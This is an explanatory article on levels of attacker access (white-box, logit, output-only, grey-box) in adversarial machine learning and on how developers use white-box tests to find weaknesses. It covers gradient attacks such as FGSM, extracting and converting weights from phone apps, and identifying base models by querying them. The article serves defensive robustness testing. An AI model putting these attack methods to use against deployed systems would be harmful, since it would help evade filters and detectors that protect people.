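# White-box and black-box access in adversarial machine learning, and how developers use white-box attacks to find and repair weaknesses

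## Levels of access and what each means

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make trained models fail, and how developers can stop them. For example, a spammer might reword an email until a filter lets it through, and a tester working for the developer might do the same before the filter goes into service. The difficulty depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker with a copy of the filter has white-box access and can calculate which change to the email will help most, while one who can only send emails and watch which ones arrive has black-box access and has to experiment. Both terms cover several different kinds of access, so a claim that a model "withstood attack" means little until the testers state what access they had.

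### A classifier with two pixels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as cat and dog. A neural network does this with a long chain of arithmetic. The layout of the chain is the model's architecture, and the numbers that training adjusts are its weights. The arithmetic produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the network outputs the class with the largest logit. The softmax, a standard formula, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

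Suppose an image has just two pixels, with brightnesses $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and training has produced these scores:

$$z_{\text{cat}} = 3x_1 + x_2 \qquad z_{\text{dog}} = x_1 + 4x_2$$

The image (0.6, 0.3) gets logits of 2.1 for cat and 1.8 for dog. The answer is cat, with a probability of about 57%.

The loss measures how badly the model does on an input with a known answer. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class, which is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident mistake. If the image shows a cat and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.574, the loss is −ln 0.574, or about 0.55.

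The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each part of the input changes. Here it is (−0.85, +1.28), so brightening the first pixel lowers the loss and brightening the second raises it. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. Attackers apply the same technique to the input, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues explained in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015).

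If the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1, darkening the first and brightening the second gives (0.5, 0.4), with logits of 1.9 for cat and 2.1 for dog, so the answer changes from cat to dog. The other three ways of changing both pixels by 0.1 don't change the answer. With two pixels, an attacker could try all four combinations. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels and therefore $2^{784}$ combinations, but the attacker can use the gradient to find the most promising one in a single calculation.

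A language model is also a classifier, and its classes are the many tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary. It runs repeatedly, each time assigning a logit to every token, and the software picks the next token from those scores.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

The altered image (0.5, 0.4) is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed to make a model err. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which used an optimisation method to search for the smallest change that would make an image classifier give a chosen wrong answer. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable to people, but the model was still right 51% of the time.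 The failures therefore depended much more on the direction of the change than on its size, and the method needed the model's weights to find that direction.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first published in 2013, developed gradient attacks independently while working on a more practical problem, how to get malicious PDF files past a detector. An attacker cannot freely delete content from a PDF, so the permitted changes are very different from faint noise on a photograph.

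Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal definition. For an original input $x$ and a distance measure $D$, an adversarial example is an input $x'$ with $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$ that the model misclassifies. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. In the two-pixel case, $D$ is the largest change to any single pixel and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. They note that for malware, the size of the change may not matter as long as the program still does its harm.

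Whether an attack counts as successful therefore depends on the threat model, which states the rules and has three parts.

- The goal is what the attacker wants. Any wrong answer may do, or only one particular wrong answer. A malware author gains nothing from making a detector flag harmless files.
- The capability is what the attacker can change, including the perturbation budget.
- The knowledge is what the attacker knows or can see.

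*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) roughly defines knowledge as what the attacker has access to and capability as what the attacker can alter. Permission to send queries could count as either. Biggio and colleagues count feedback from the classifier as knowledge, while *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a widely used taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists query access as a capability. The choice matters little as long as the threat model mentions query access. Without a threat model, Carlini and colleagues argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

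### The levels

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) clearly defines three levels of access for its attacks, which broke twelve published defences for language models.

With **white-box access**, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can observe its internal values and compute the gradient of any internal value or output with respect to the input or the weights.

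With **logit access**, the attacker can submit any input and receives the scores for all classes or tokens, as either logits or probabilities. Probabilities are almost as useful as logits because the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

With **output-only access**, the attacker can submit any input but gets back only the final label or the generated text.

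**Grey-box access** is partial knowledge of a model, between black-box and white-box. In the standard example, the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. They can train a surrogate, a model of the same design that they have full access to, and attack that instead.

| Level | What the attacker gets | What the attacker can compute | On the two-pixel classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture, weights, internal values | Exact gradients; altered copies of the model, through further training | The gradient (−0.85, 1.28), in one calculation |
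| Logit | Scores for every class or token | The loss on any input tried; an estimate of the gradient from differences between scores | About (−0.85, 1.29), from three queries |
| Output-only | The final label or text | Whether an input worked; where the label flips between two inputs | With the first pixel at 0.6, the label flips when the second passes 0.4; eight halvings of the range 0.3 to 0.5 locate this to within 0.001 |
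| Grey-box (architecture known, weights unknown) | The design, and perhaps similar data | Exact gradients of a surrogate, which may or may not resemble the target's | Each score is a weighted sum of the pixels; the attacker must estimate the four weights |

The three queries in the logit row are the original image and two copies, each with one pixel brighter by 0.01. The loss falls by about 0.0085 in one copy and rises by about 0.0129 in the other. Dividing each change by 0.01 gives an estimate of the gradient for that pixel. The method needs one extra query per pixel, so estimating the full gradient for a 784-pixel image takes 785 queries.

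An attacker who sees only the output label and makes the same tiny changes gets "cat" three times and learns almost nothing. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) notes that labels carry less information than probabilities, and that real attackers more often have only labels. The paper also gave the first practical demonstration that labels can be enough for an attack. Papernot and colleagues used labels to train a surrogate model, and attacks computed on the surrogate fooled classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google.

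Some interfaces fall between the rows, such as those that return scores for only the top few classes, which give less than logit access but more than output-only access. Some attackers have less than output-only access. The 2015 taxonomy of Papernot and colleagues includes an attacker who, like an eavesdropper, can collect input-output pairs but cannot choose the inputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) has a "no-box" category for attackers with no knowledge and no direct access.

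None of these levels determines how much computing power the attacker has. Nasr and colleagues assume a great deal in every setting, because they don't consider a defence meaningfully secure if a day's work on rented processors can break it. The query budget, meaning the number of inputs an attacker can submit before running out of money or being blocked, is also a separate part of the threat model.

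### Where definitions differ

Other authors draw the boundaries elsewhere, and the differences are large enough to change the label on the same test.

Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training, such as how long to train). They list an attacker who knows the model and its weights but not the training data as a grey-box case. Taken literally, this means that anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, is a grey-box attacker if the maker kept the training data private. Under the definition of Nasr and colleagues, the same person has white-box access. The NIST document is also not quite consistent, since in its passage on white-box evasion attacks the attacker needs to know only the architecture and the parameters.

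For adversarial examples, the narrower definition is more useful. In 2015, Papernot and colleagues built an attack that needed only the architecture and weights, and it succeeded 97% of the time on handwritten digits. (Their paper uses "architecture" to include the weights.) Training data are valuable mainly to an attacker who lacks the weights and wants to train a good surrogate.

Sources also disagree about how to classify access to scores. Vassilev and colleagues class attacks that use confidence scores as black-box, along with attacks that use only labels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classes access to the probabilities a language model samples from as grey-box. A report of "black-box testing" might therefore describe access to logits or only to outputs. This matters because an attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient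 after a few queries, while one who sees only labels might get the same label each time.

Casper and colleagues define levels of access for outside auditors, who they argue should have more than query access. Their white-box level includes the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further to see what changes. At their "de facto white-box" level, an auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system: code, documentation, training data, hyperparameters, and internal test results. The NIST taxonomy counts much of this information as white-box knowledge, but separating it makes sense because an auditor can have extensive documentation and still be unable to run a single query.

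### Knowing the weights and knowing the defence

Developers usually deploy a model with added defenses: they put filters in front of it, clean up its inputs, or have a second model screen its outputs. An attacker may know the model's weights but nothing about these defenses, or may have read a full description of the filter without seeing the weights. For example, if a company runs a publicly downloadable chat model behind a private filter, an attacker has white-box access to the model but output-only access to the product.

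Several definitions of white-box access therefore include the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give the attacker the architecture, the weights and the defence. They withhold only the random numbers that the defence draws while running, though the attacker knows their distribution. An attack designed around a particular defence is called an adaptive attack, and Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who does not know the defence is there. They regard surviving such an attacker as a bare minimum that implies nothing about whether the defence will survive the next attack. They take the same position on black-box threat models, because the developer should not count on the method staying secret even if the attacker cannot get the weights.

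They do allow a defence to keep a secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody should be able to work it out by querying the system. Random noise that the software draws afresh for each input meets both conditions. A fixed list of numbers that the software adds to every output breaks the second, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one to recover the list.

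### Why the levels are nested

Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and read its logits. Anyone who has the logits can pick the largest and so has the label. Every attack that works from labels is therefore available to an attacker with logit access, and every attack that works from logits is available to an attacker with white-box access. Write $A$ for the set of attacks possible at each level and $S(a)$ for the success rate of attack $a$. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so

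$$\max_{a \in A_{\text{output}}} S(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A_{\text{logit}}} S(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A_{\text{white}}} S(a)$$

This holds only when the goal, the perturbation budget and the computing power are the same throughout, and when white-box access covers the whole system. The attacker who downloaded the chat model but cannot query the company's product has no place in this ranking, because some attacks need the filter's responses, which a copy of the model does not provide. Grey-box attackers cannot always be ranked against each other either. If one knows the architecture but cannot send queries, and another can only send queries, each has something the other lacks.

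The inequality also concerns the best possible attack at each level, which nobody ever has, so a particular black-box algorithm can beat a particular white-box one. Suppose the developer of the two-pixel classifier adds a step that rounds each brightness to one decimal place. The scores are now flat between jumps, so the gradient at (0.6, 0.3) is (0, 0) and an attack that follows the gradient never moves. A tester with output-only access who tries all four combinations of ±0.1 will still find (0.5, 0.4), which the model still classifies as dog. The model is as vulnerable to that change as before, but the white-box algorithm's success rate is zero. Athalye and colleagues treat black-box attacks beating white-box ones as a symptom of gradient masking, a defect that makes gradients useless to an attack while the model stays vulnerable. A white-box attacker who notices the rounding can ignore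 it and use the gradient of the original formula, or can try the four combinations too.

With language models, the level of access is an even weaker guide to which attack was used. Text comes in discrete tokens, so an attacker can't change a word by a small amount such as 0.01, and Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on these models unreliable. They generally recommend methods that search over text directly, which do not need the weights. Testers who report white-box access could have used the weights, but they may have run an attack that didn't.

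The underlying quantity makes the same point in a different way. One common definition of robustness, which Carlini and colleagues give, is the average over inputs of the worst loss within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $L$ is the loss and $y$ is the right answer. The formula does not include the attacker's knowledge, because access affects only the chance of finding an adversarial example within the budget, not whether one exists. Computing the maximum exactly is usually infeasible, so testers approximate it with the strongest attack they can build. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but a failed attack could mean either that the model is robust or that the search was poor. The more access the testers had, the less likely it is that a poor search explains the failure.

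### Why assume the attacker knows so much

Cryptographers have already settled a version of this question. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. One was that the system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that a cipher's security must rest on the choice of keys alone and everything else should count as public knowledge. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it as "the enemy knows the system".

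In machine learning, the principle plainly covers the design of a defence. Whether it covers the weights is less obvious. Weights make a poor key, though a developer might object that they are the key, the one thing it is legitimate to hide. A leaked key should be easy to replace, but replacing leaked weights means training the model again. Even that may not help much, since Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another trained on different data. Using a key should also reveal nothing about it, yet Papernot and colleagues used a hidden model's labels to train surrogates that copied its behaviour well enough for them to attack it.

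Vassilev and colleagues give a plainer reason for studying white-box attackers, which is to test systems against the worst case and judge proposed mitigations. They concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and call black-box attacks the most practical. Ordinary testing is bad at finding worst cases. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. A tester who has the model's weights can instead search for failures deliberately, as an attacker would.

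## Deciding what access an attacker has

Developers have the weights of their own models, so they can nearly always run a white-box test. Whether an outsider could carry out the same attack depends on facts about the product, such as where copies of the weights are stored and what the interface returns. Without those facts, a developer can't tell whether a white-box result describes attackers they may soon face or only a worst case.

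### Listing the exposures

A workable procedure has six steps.

1. Write down every component that an input passes through, including filters, clean-up steps and human reviewers.
2. For each model among them, list who can get the weights, the scores or the outputs today. Count old versions, and copies that customers and contractors hold.
3. Trace the model's ancestry. If training started from someone else's model, note which one and whether the public can download it.
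4. Estimate the query budget for an ordinary user and for one who opens many accounts.
5. List what could change while the product is in service, such as a phone version, a theft or a decision to publish the weights.
6. Choose the access level for the main test from the strongest exposure that exists today. Then run a white-box test as well, if the weights are to hand, and report the two results separately.

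| Exposure | What an outsider gets | Level to test |
|---|---|---|
| The product runs a model from a public hub | The exact weights | White-box |
| The product runs a private fine-tune of a hub model | The original weights, without the changes from fine-tuning | Grey-box: compute attacks on the original and try them on the product |
| The weights ship inside a phone app or a program for home computers | The exact weights, after some work to extract them | White-box |
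| The interface returns scores | Scores for each input | Logit |
| The interface returns only a label or text | Outputs for each input | Output-only |
| Outsiders see no response at all | Nothing directly | Blind changes, or attacks computed on a surrogate |
| Someone steals or leaks the weights | The exact weights, from that day on | White-box |

The same product often gives an attacker more than one kind of access. A company might keep its best model on a server that returns only labels, and put a smaller version in a phone app so that the feature works offline. An attacker can take the small model out of the app and use it as a surrogate for the large one.

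### The model-hub argument

A model hub is a public site from which anyone can download trained models. The largest, Hugging Face, hosts well over a million. People who defend white-box testing often point to the hubs as the reason white-box attacks are realistic, and their argument needs three premises:

- Availability: attackers can download the deployed model or an ancestor of it.
- Identification: attackers can work out which model to download.
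- Transfer: attacks computed on the download also work on the product.

If the product runs the downloaded weights unchanged, with no other components around them, an attack that works on those weights also works on the product, because both compute the same function. Otherwise, whether the attack transfers has to be tested. One defence, PubDef, assumes that real attackers will develop attacks on public models and transfer them to their targets.

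The size of the hubs is weak evidence for availability, because a hub could hold a million models that hardly any product uses. A more relevant measure is the share of deployed systems that run a public model or a model derived from one, and the best evidence on that comes from asking the people who build those systems.

### What practitioners report

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, which Kathrin Grosse and three colleagues ran between April and July 2023. Each respondent picked one project and said which parts of it third parties could access.

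| Condition | Share of respondents | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Third parties can access the weights | 7.7% | 21 |
| The conditions for white-box evasion hold | 4.1% | 11 |
| The conditions for black-box evasion hold | 34.6% | 94 |
| The project fine-tunes a third-party model | 48.1% | 130 |

Evasion here means using adversarial examples against a deployed model. The figure falls from 7.7% to 4.1% because the attacker must also be able to submit inputs. Someone who has the weights of a factory's inspection model can't use them without a way to put something in front of the factory's camera. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than is realistic.

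The 4.1% represents only 11 of 271 respondents, whom the researchers recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 7%. The total also includes respondents who skipped questions. Excluding everyone who skipped any of the four main access questions would raise the figure only to about 5.4%.

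A bigger reason to think the figure is too low is that the question asked about the respondent's own model. A team that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result private would truthfully answer that nobody else can access the weights, but an attacker could still download the original model and compute gradients on it. A respondent whose weights are stored inside a phone app might also have answered "not accessible", and few people would know about a leak unless someone told them. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the channels practitioners know about, and that the real threat may be higher.

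The 48.1% figure, by contrast, counts too many projects. The questionnaire defined third-party models as models "not trained on your own data", which covers models from a hub but also models licensed from a supplier that may never have published the weights. The figure also includes projects whose models no outsider can query. In a separate question, 39.5% of respondents said that third parties could query their model. If fine-tuning and open querying were unrelated, about 19% of projects (0.481 × 0.395) would have both, but the paper doesn't give the actual overlap. The questionnaire also had no question about whether an outsider could identify the original model.

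The survey's estimates of availability range from a few percent of projects to almost half, which is too wide to settle the question for a particular developer. That developer can look up where their own model came from. A colleague may not have done so already, since Grosse and colleagues found no statistically significant link between respondents' knowledge of AI security and how much access their projects gave to outsiders.

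About 16% of respondents in the sample allowed fewer than 100 queries and about 16% set no limit, while only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000. Yet eight of the eleven black-box attacks that the researchers used for comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. A tester who copies a query budget from a research paper may therefore be testing for an attacker the product will never face.

These figures describe 2023. They also largely leave out companies that rent a closed model and build on it, because the researchers didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with a service such as ChatGPT.

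### Working out which model it is

An attacker can sometimes easily identify the model a product is built on, because companies name it in documentation and press releases. Some licences require them to name it. Meta's licence for Llama 3, for example, requires products built on the model to display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3".

Without a statement of that kind, an attacker can still guess how a system was built. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) are mostly sceptical about white-box attacks, but they note that developers of image systems very often start from networks trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. That makes some details of such a system easy to guess.

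An attacker who can query the product can also compare its answers with those of candidate models. Suppose the product returns only "cat" or "dog" and the attacker has a million candidates. In the worst case, each answer rules out no more than half of the remaining candidates, so guaranteeing a single match takes at least 20 queries, since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. Twenty queries are enough only if the attacker can find inputs that split the remaining candidates evenly and the product runs one of the candidates unchanged. If the product has been fine-tuned, it will disagree with the original model on some inputs, so the attacker has to look for the candidate that agrees with it most often. On the other hand, scores or text would rule out candidates faster than labels, and there are usually far fewer than a million plausible candidates.

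An attacker may not need to know exactly which base model a developer used. If there are ten plausible candidates, they can prepare an attack on each and submit all ten. Vassilev and colleagues also describe methods that compute attacks on a set of models without first querying the target. Refusing to name the base model therefore gives a developer some delay, but probably not much more.

Identification fails more clearly when an outsider can't see the product's output. A company's network intrusion detector, which watches traffic for signs of an attack, sends its alerts to the security team, so an outsider can't compare them with anything.

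### Weights inside apps

A developer who puts a model on users' phones gives each user a copy. The model may still look like a black box, because the software that runs it often can't compute gradients. This is true of TensorFlow Lite, a widely used format for phone models, and earlier researchers who attacked such models mostly used surrogate models instead.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, tested how much protection a model gets from being deployed in a format that doesn't support gradients. They collected 173,905 Android apps from Google Play, found TensorFlow Lite code in 674, and extracted 244 models. Existing tools could convert 16 of these models into a format that supports gradients.

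Most of the failures came from the way phone models save space. To use less memory, the file might store each weight as a whole number from 0 to 255, along with two constants for converting it back:

$$\text{weight} = (\text{stored number} - \text{zero point}) \times \text{scale}$$

With a zero point of 128 and a scale of 0.02, a stored value of 178 represents a weight of 1.0. The existing tools kept this conversion as an extra operation inside the network, which the gradient software couldn't handle. Zhou and colleagues did the conversion once, stored the results as ordinary weights, and deleted the extra operation. They replaced other unsupported operations with equivalent combinations of standard ones. Their automated tool converted 226 of the 244 models (92.6%), and the outputs of most converted models differed from the originals by less than 0.1% of the output range.

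Attacks computed on the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for earlier methods based on surrogates, and used perturbations a hundred times smaller. This is a reason for developers to count a model in an app as white-box even if its file format seems to prevent that access. The surrogates' low success rate is also a reason for caution about the hub argument, because a public model that merely resembles the target can be a poor substitute for it.

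The study can't show how common the exposure is. Only about 0.4% of the apps contained TensorFlow Lite code, but Zhou and colleagues didn't search for models in other formats, and the collection dates from 2021 and 2022.

### Theft and leaks

Weights can also leak after a developer restricts access to them. In February 2023, Meta released its first LLaMA language model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. Deleting the file from one site doesn't remove the copies people have already made.

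Other leaks expose only part of what an attacker wants. Raff and colleagues describe a facial recognition service whose badly configured web server left its code and training data open to the public. Even without the weights, someone who has both could train a close surrogate. Raff and colleagues regard robustness in such cases as a second line of defence, since the attack becomes possible only after ordinary security has failed.

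That is a reason to spend money on ordinary security first, but a weaker reason to skip testing white-box attacks, because a developer who learns of a leak will want to know that day how bad the consequences are.

### The case that real attackers don't bother

Even an attacker who could get the weights might not use them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers defeat machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that practitioners have been right to give defences against research-style attacks a low priority. Its authors include people from Meta, the security firm Robust Intelligence and Norton's research group.

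Researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that trick people into giving up passwords. The detector compares a page's appearance with that of known brands and passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Vassilev and colleagues report that there were 4,600 uncertain pages in the July 2022 sample, but the number is about 9,000 in the researchers' own slides. From these pages, the researchers picked out 100 that appeared to evade the detector on purpose. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, all decades-old tricks.

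Vassilev and colleagues report a similar pattern in face recognition, with attacks that don't need the model's weights. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, many by people trying to claim pandemic unemployment benefits fraudulently. They wore masks, or used deepfakes or pictures of other people. In a later case, prosecutors said a man wore wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

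An attacker's choice of method depends partly on the time and effort it takes. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past every layer. The top layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker who is paid by results might prefer the third-placed team's method, although it would rank lower in a research paper that counts only queries.

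The objection is strongest for intrusion detection. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (first posted in 2023, revised in 2026), elShehaby and Matrawy consider it highly improbable that an outsider could learn the details of a detector that a company built for itself. Even a standard product's settings would vary from one site to another. The attacker also can't see the detector's outputs, and has to alter real network traffic without breaking it or making the attack harmless. Some studies assume an attacker who controls the detector well enough to query it freely. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that such a person could use trial and error, and that the company would by then have a much larger problem than adversarial examples.

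Raff and colleagues put the economic argument into a formula. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

$$(1-p)(1-A) + p = 1 - A + z, \quad\text{which gives}\quad z = pA$$

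If a standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model is worthwhile only if its accuracy stays above 94.05%. If one input in ten thousand is an attack, its accuracy must drop by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Training a robust model can also cost a hundred times as much or more, which these thresholds don't include. The researchers conclude that most companies should not build robust models.

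As they recognise, the formula's result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack is as harmful as an ordinary error. If it is a hundred times as harmful, the acceptable loss at one attack in ten thousand rises to about 0.94 percentage points, nearly the same as in the first example. The calculation also concerns the loss from robust training. Testing takes much less effort, and a developer can run a test and then decide that the repair isn't worth it.

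### Why a white-box test can still be worth running

There is good evidence that attackers use simple methods, but weaker evidence that they never use gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues write on their conference poster that maybe real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently accept a page. An incident database likewise depends on somebody noticing the attack and understanding how it worked.

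An attacker's access also depends on how long the secrecy lasts. Raff and colleagues themselves make exceptions for two situations, a theft of data and a product that ships to its users. Their example of a shipped product is Cylance, an antivirus program that used a machine-learning detector. Researchers worked out from the program which strings of text it associated with safe files, and adding those strings to malicious files made the detector accept them. Anyone could buy a copy, so the maker could not keep the detector's workings private.

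Tools also reduce the work an attack takes. Existing software could convert fewer than one in ten of the models used on phones until Zhou and colleagues automated the conversion and published their tool. Calculating gradients is even easier. For a 2026 paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy used an off-the-shelf library to attack about 2,200 model configurations. Easier gradient calculations don't remove the other work, though. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who wrote that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without an obvious signature, not the optimisation.

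An attacker who never computes a gradient can still find a weakness that a gradient would have revealed. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which studies the file classifier used by Gmail, considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best. The search is otherwise the same as the gradient attack. Developers can therefore use gradients to quickly find weaknesses that such an attacker might discover with more time.

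The main reply, however, is that a forecast and a worst-case test answer different questions. Suppose that attacks on a product succeed 5% of the time without the weights and 90% of the time with them, and that there is a 10% chance that a given attacker has the weights. The overall success rate is

$$0.1 \times 0.90 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.135$$

Two thirds of that total comes from the unlikely case. These numbers are invented, but a developer needs a white-box result to do the calculation for a real product, because testing only at the likely level of access leaves the larger term unknown.

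If a model withstands a thorough white-box search, that result also still applies after the weights leak, unlike a result from an output-only test. In the 2026 paper, elShehaby and Matrawy call white-box access to an intrusion detector highly unrealistic, but they use it because they reason that a model that holds up under such harsh assumptions should do even better in practice.

That reasoning may not hold for their own best models. They attribute those models' robustness partly to gradient masking, so an attacker who guesses might still succeed. A white-box test covers weaker attackers only if the tester also tries the attacks they would use.

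### Three decisions

A marketplace might screen sellers' photographs with an open-weight image classifier, running the public weights unchanged and naming the model on its website. Sellers see only "accepted" or "rejected", but an attacker can identify the model, download its weights and perfect a photograph at home before uploading it once. The main test should therefore be white-box. If a private filter checks photographs before the classifier does, the developer should also run a test in which the attacker has the classifier's weights but sees only the final decision, because that is the access a seller has today. The query budget matters little for the classifier, since nobody can limit queries to a copy on someone else's computer, but it still matters for the filter.

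Suppose an insurer downloads a public language model, fine-tunes it on old claims and uses it to flag suspicious new ones. The insurer keeps the fine-tuned weights on its own servers and doesn't say which model it started from. The main test should be grey-box, meaning that the testers assume the attacker knows the parent model, compute attacks on it, and submit them to the insurer's system within a realistic query budget. An output-only test would ignore the public parent, while a fully white-box test would assume access to the fine-tuned weights, which today's attackers don't have. If claimants never learn whether the model flagged them, the testers shouldn't use that information to improve their attacks.

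The insurer should then attack the fine-tuned model directly with white-box access. If the grey-box attacks succeed 10% of the time and the white-box attacks 80%, most of the protection comes from keeping the fine-tuned weights secret. The insurer might accept that, but it must then guard the weights carefully and have a plan for replacing the model if they leak.

The last case is a company that trains its own text classifier from scratch and sells access through an interface that returns a probability for each class. The classifier has no public parent, so the hub argument applies only weakly unless some public model happens to behave similarly. The main test should use logit access and the query budget of a determined customer. If the company stops returning probabilities, it can rerun the main test with output-only access, but it shouldn't assume that the change helped. Because the company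 holds the weights, it can also run the white-box test, and it should do so before any leak of the weights.

A customer who rents that classifier can test it only through the interface. They can ask the maker for white-box results and a description of how the testers got them. If the maker has none, the customer can still report their own test results, provided they state how many queries their testers used and that the testers saw only scores.

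## Testing with full access to the model

A developer who has a model's weights can treat the search for failures as an optimisation problem. Take an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$. The tester looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss as far as possible while staying within the perturbation budget:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i$$

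Here $\delta_i$ is the change to one part of the input, such as one pixel. The tester then checks whether the model gets $x+\delta$ wrong, and repeats the search for other inputs.

Ordinary tests can miss the worst permitted change to an input because it is rare. A tester can use a gradient to find it, because one calculation shows which way to change every part of the input.

### The one-step attack

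Over short distances, the loss is close to a straight-line function of the input. If $g_i$ is the gradient for part $i$, then

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Each term in the sum involves only one part of the input, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. Where $g_i$ is positive, the best permitted change is $+\epsilon$, and where it is negative, the best is $-\epsilon$. Either way the term contributes $\epsilon|g_i|$. The whole attack is therefore

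$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this method, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The two-pixel example used it to change the model's classification from cat to dog. The gradient in that example was (−0.85, +1.28), so the straight-line formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.1 × (0.85 + 1.28), or about 0.21. The actual rise is 0.24.

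### Ten thousand small changes

A larger linear model shows why this works so much better than chance. Suppose a model takes 10,000 input values, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds the results to get a score. It outputs "yes" if the score is above zero. For one input the score is 0.5, so the output is "yes". The budget $\epsilon$ is 0.01 per value.

The gradient-sign attack moves every input by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score. Each move lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so 10,000 moves lower it by 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5, and the answer flips. Moving each input by 0.005 would have brought the score to zero, the boundary between the two answers.

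Now suppose a tester tosses a coin for each input and moves it up or down by 0.01. Each move still shifts the score by 0.0001, but about half the shifts go each way and they mostly cancel. The variance of the total is 10,000 × 0.0001², which is 0.0001, so the standard deviation is 0.01. A flip needs a fall of 0.5, or 50 standard deviations. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, limits the probability:

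$$P(\text{flip}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{0.5^2}{2 \times 0.0001}\right) = e^{-1250} \approx 10^{-543}$$

A tester who had tried a trillion random changes every second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than $10^{30}$ attempts.

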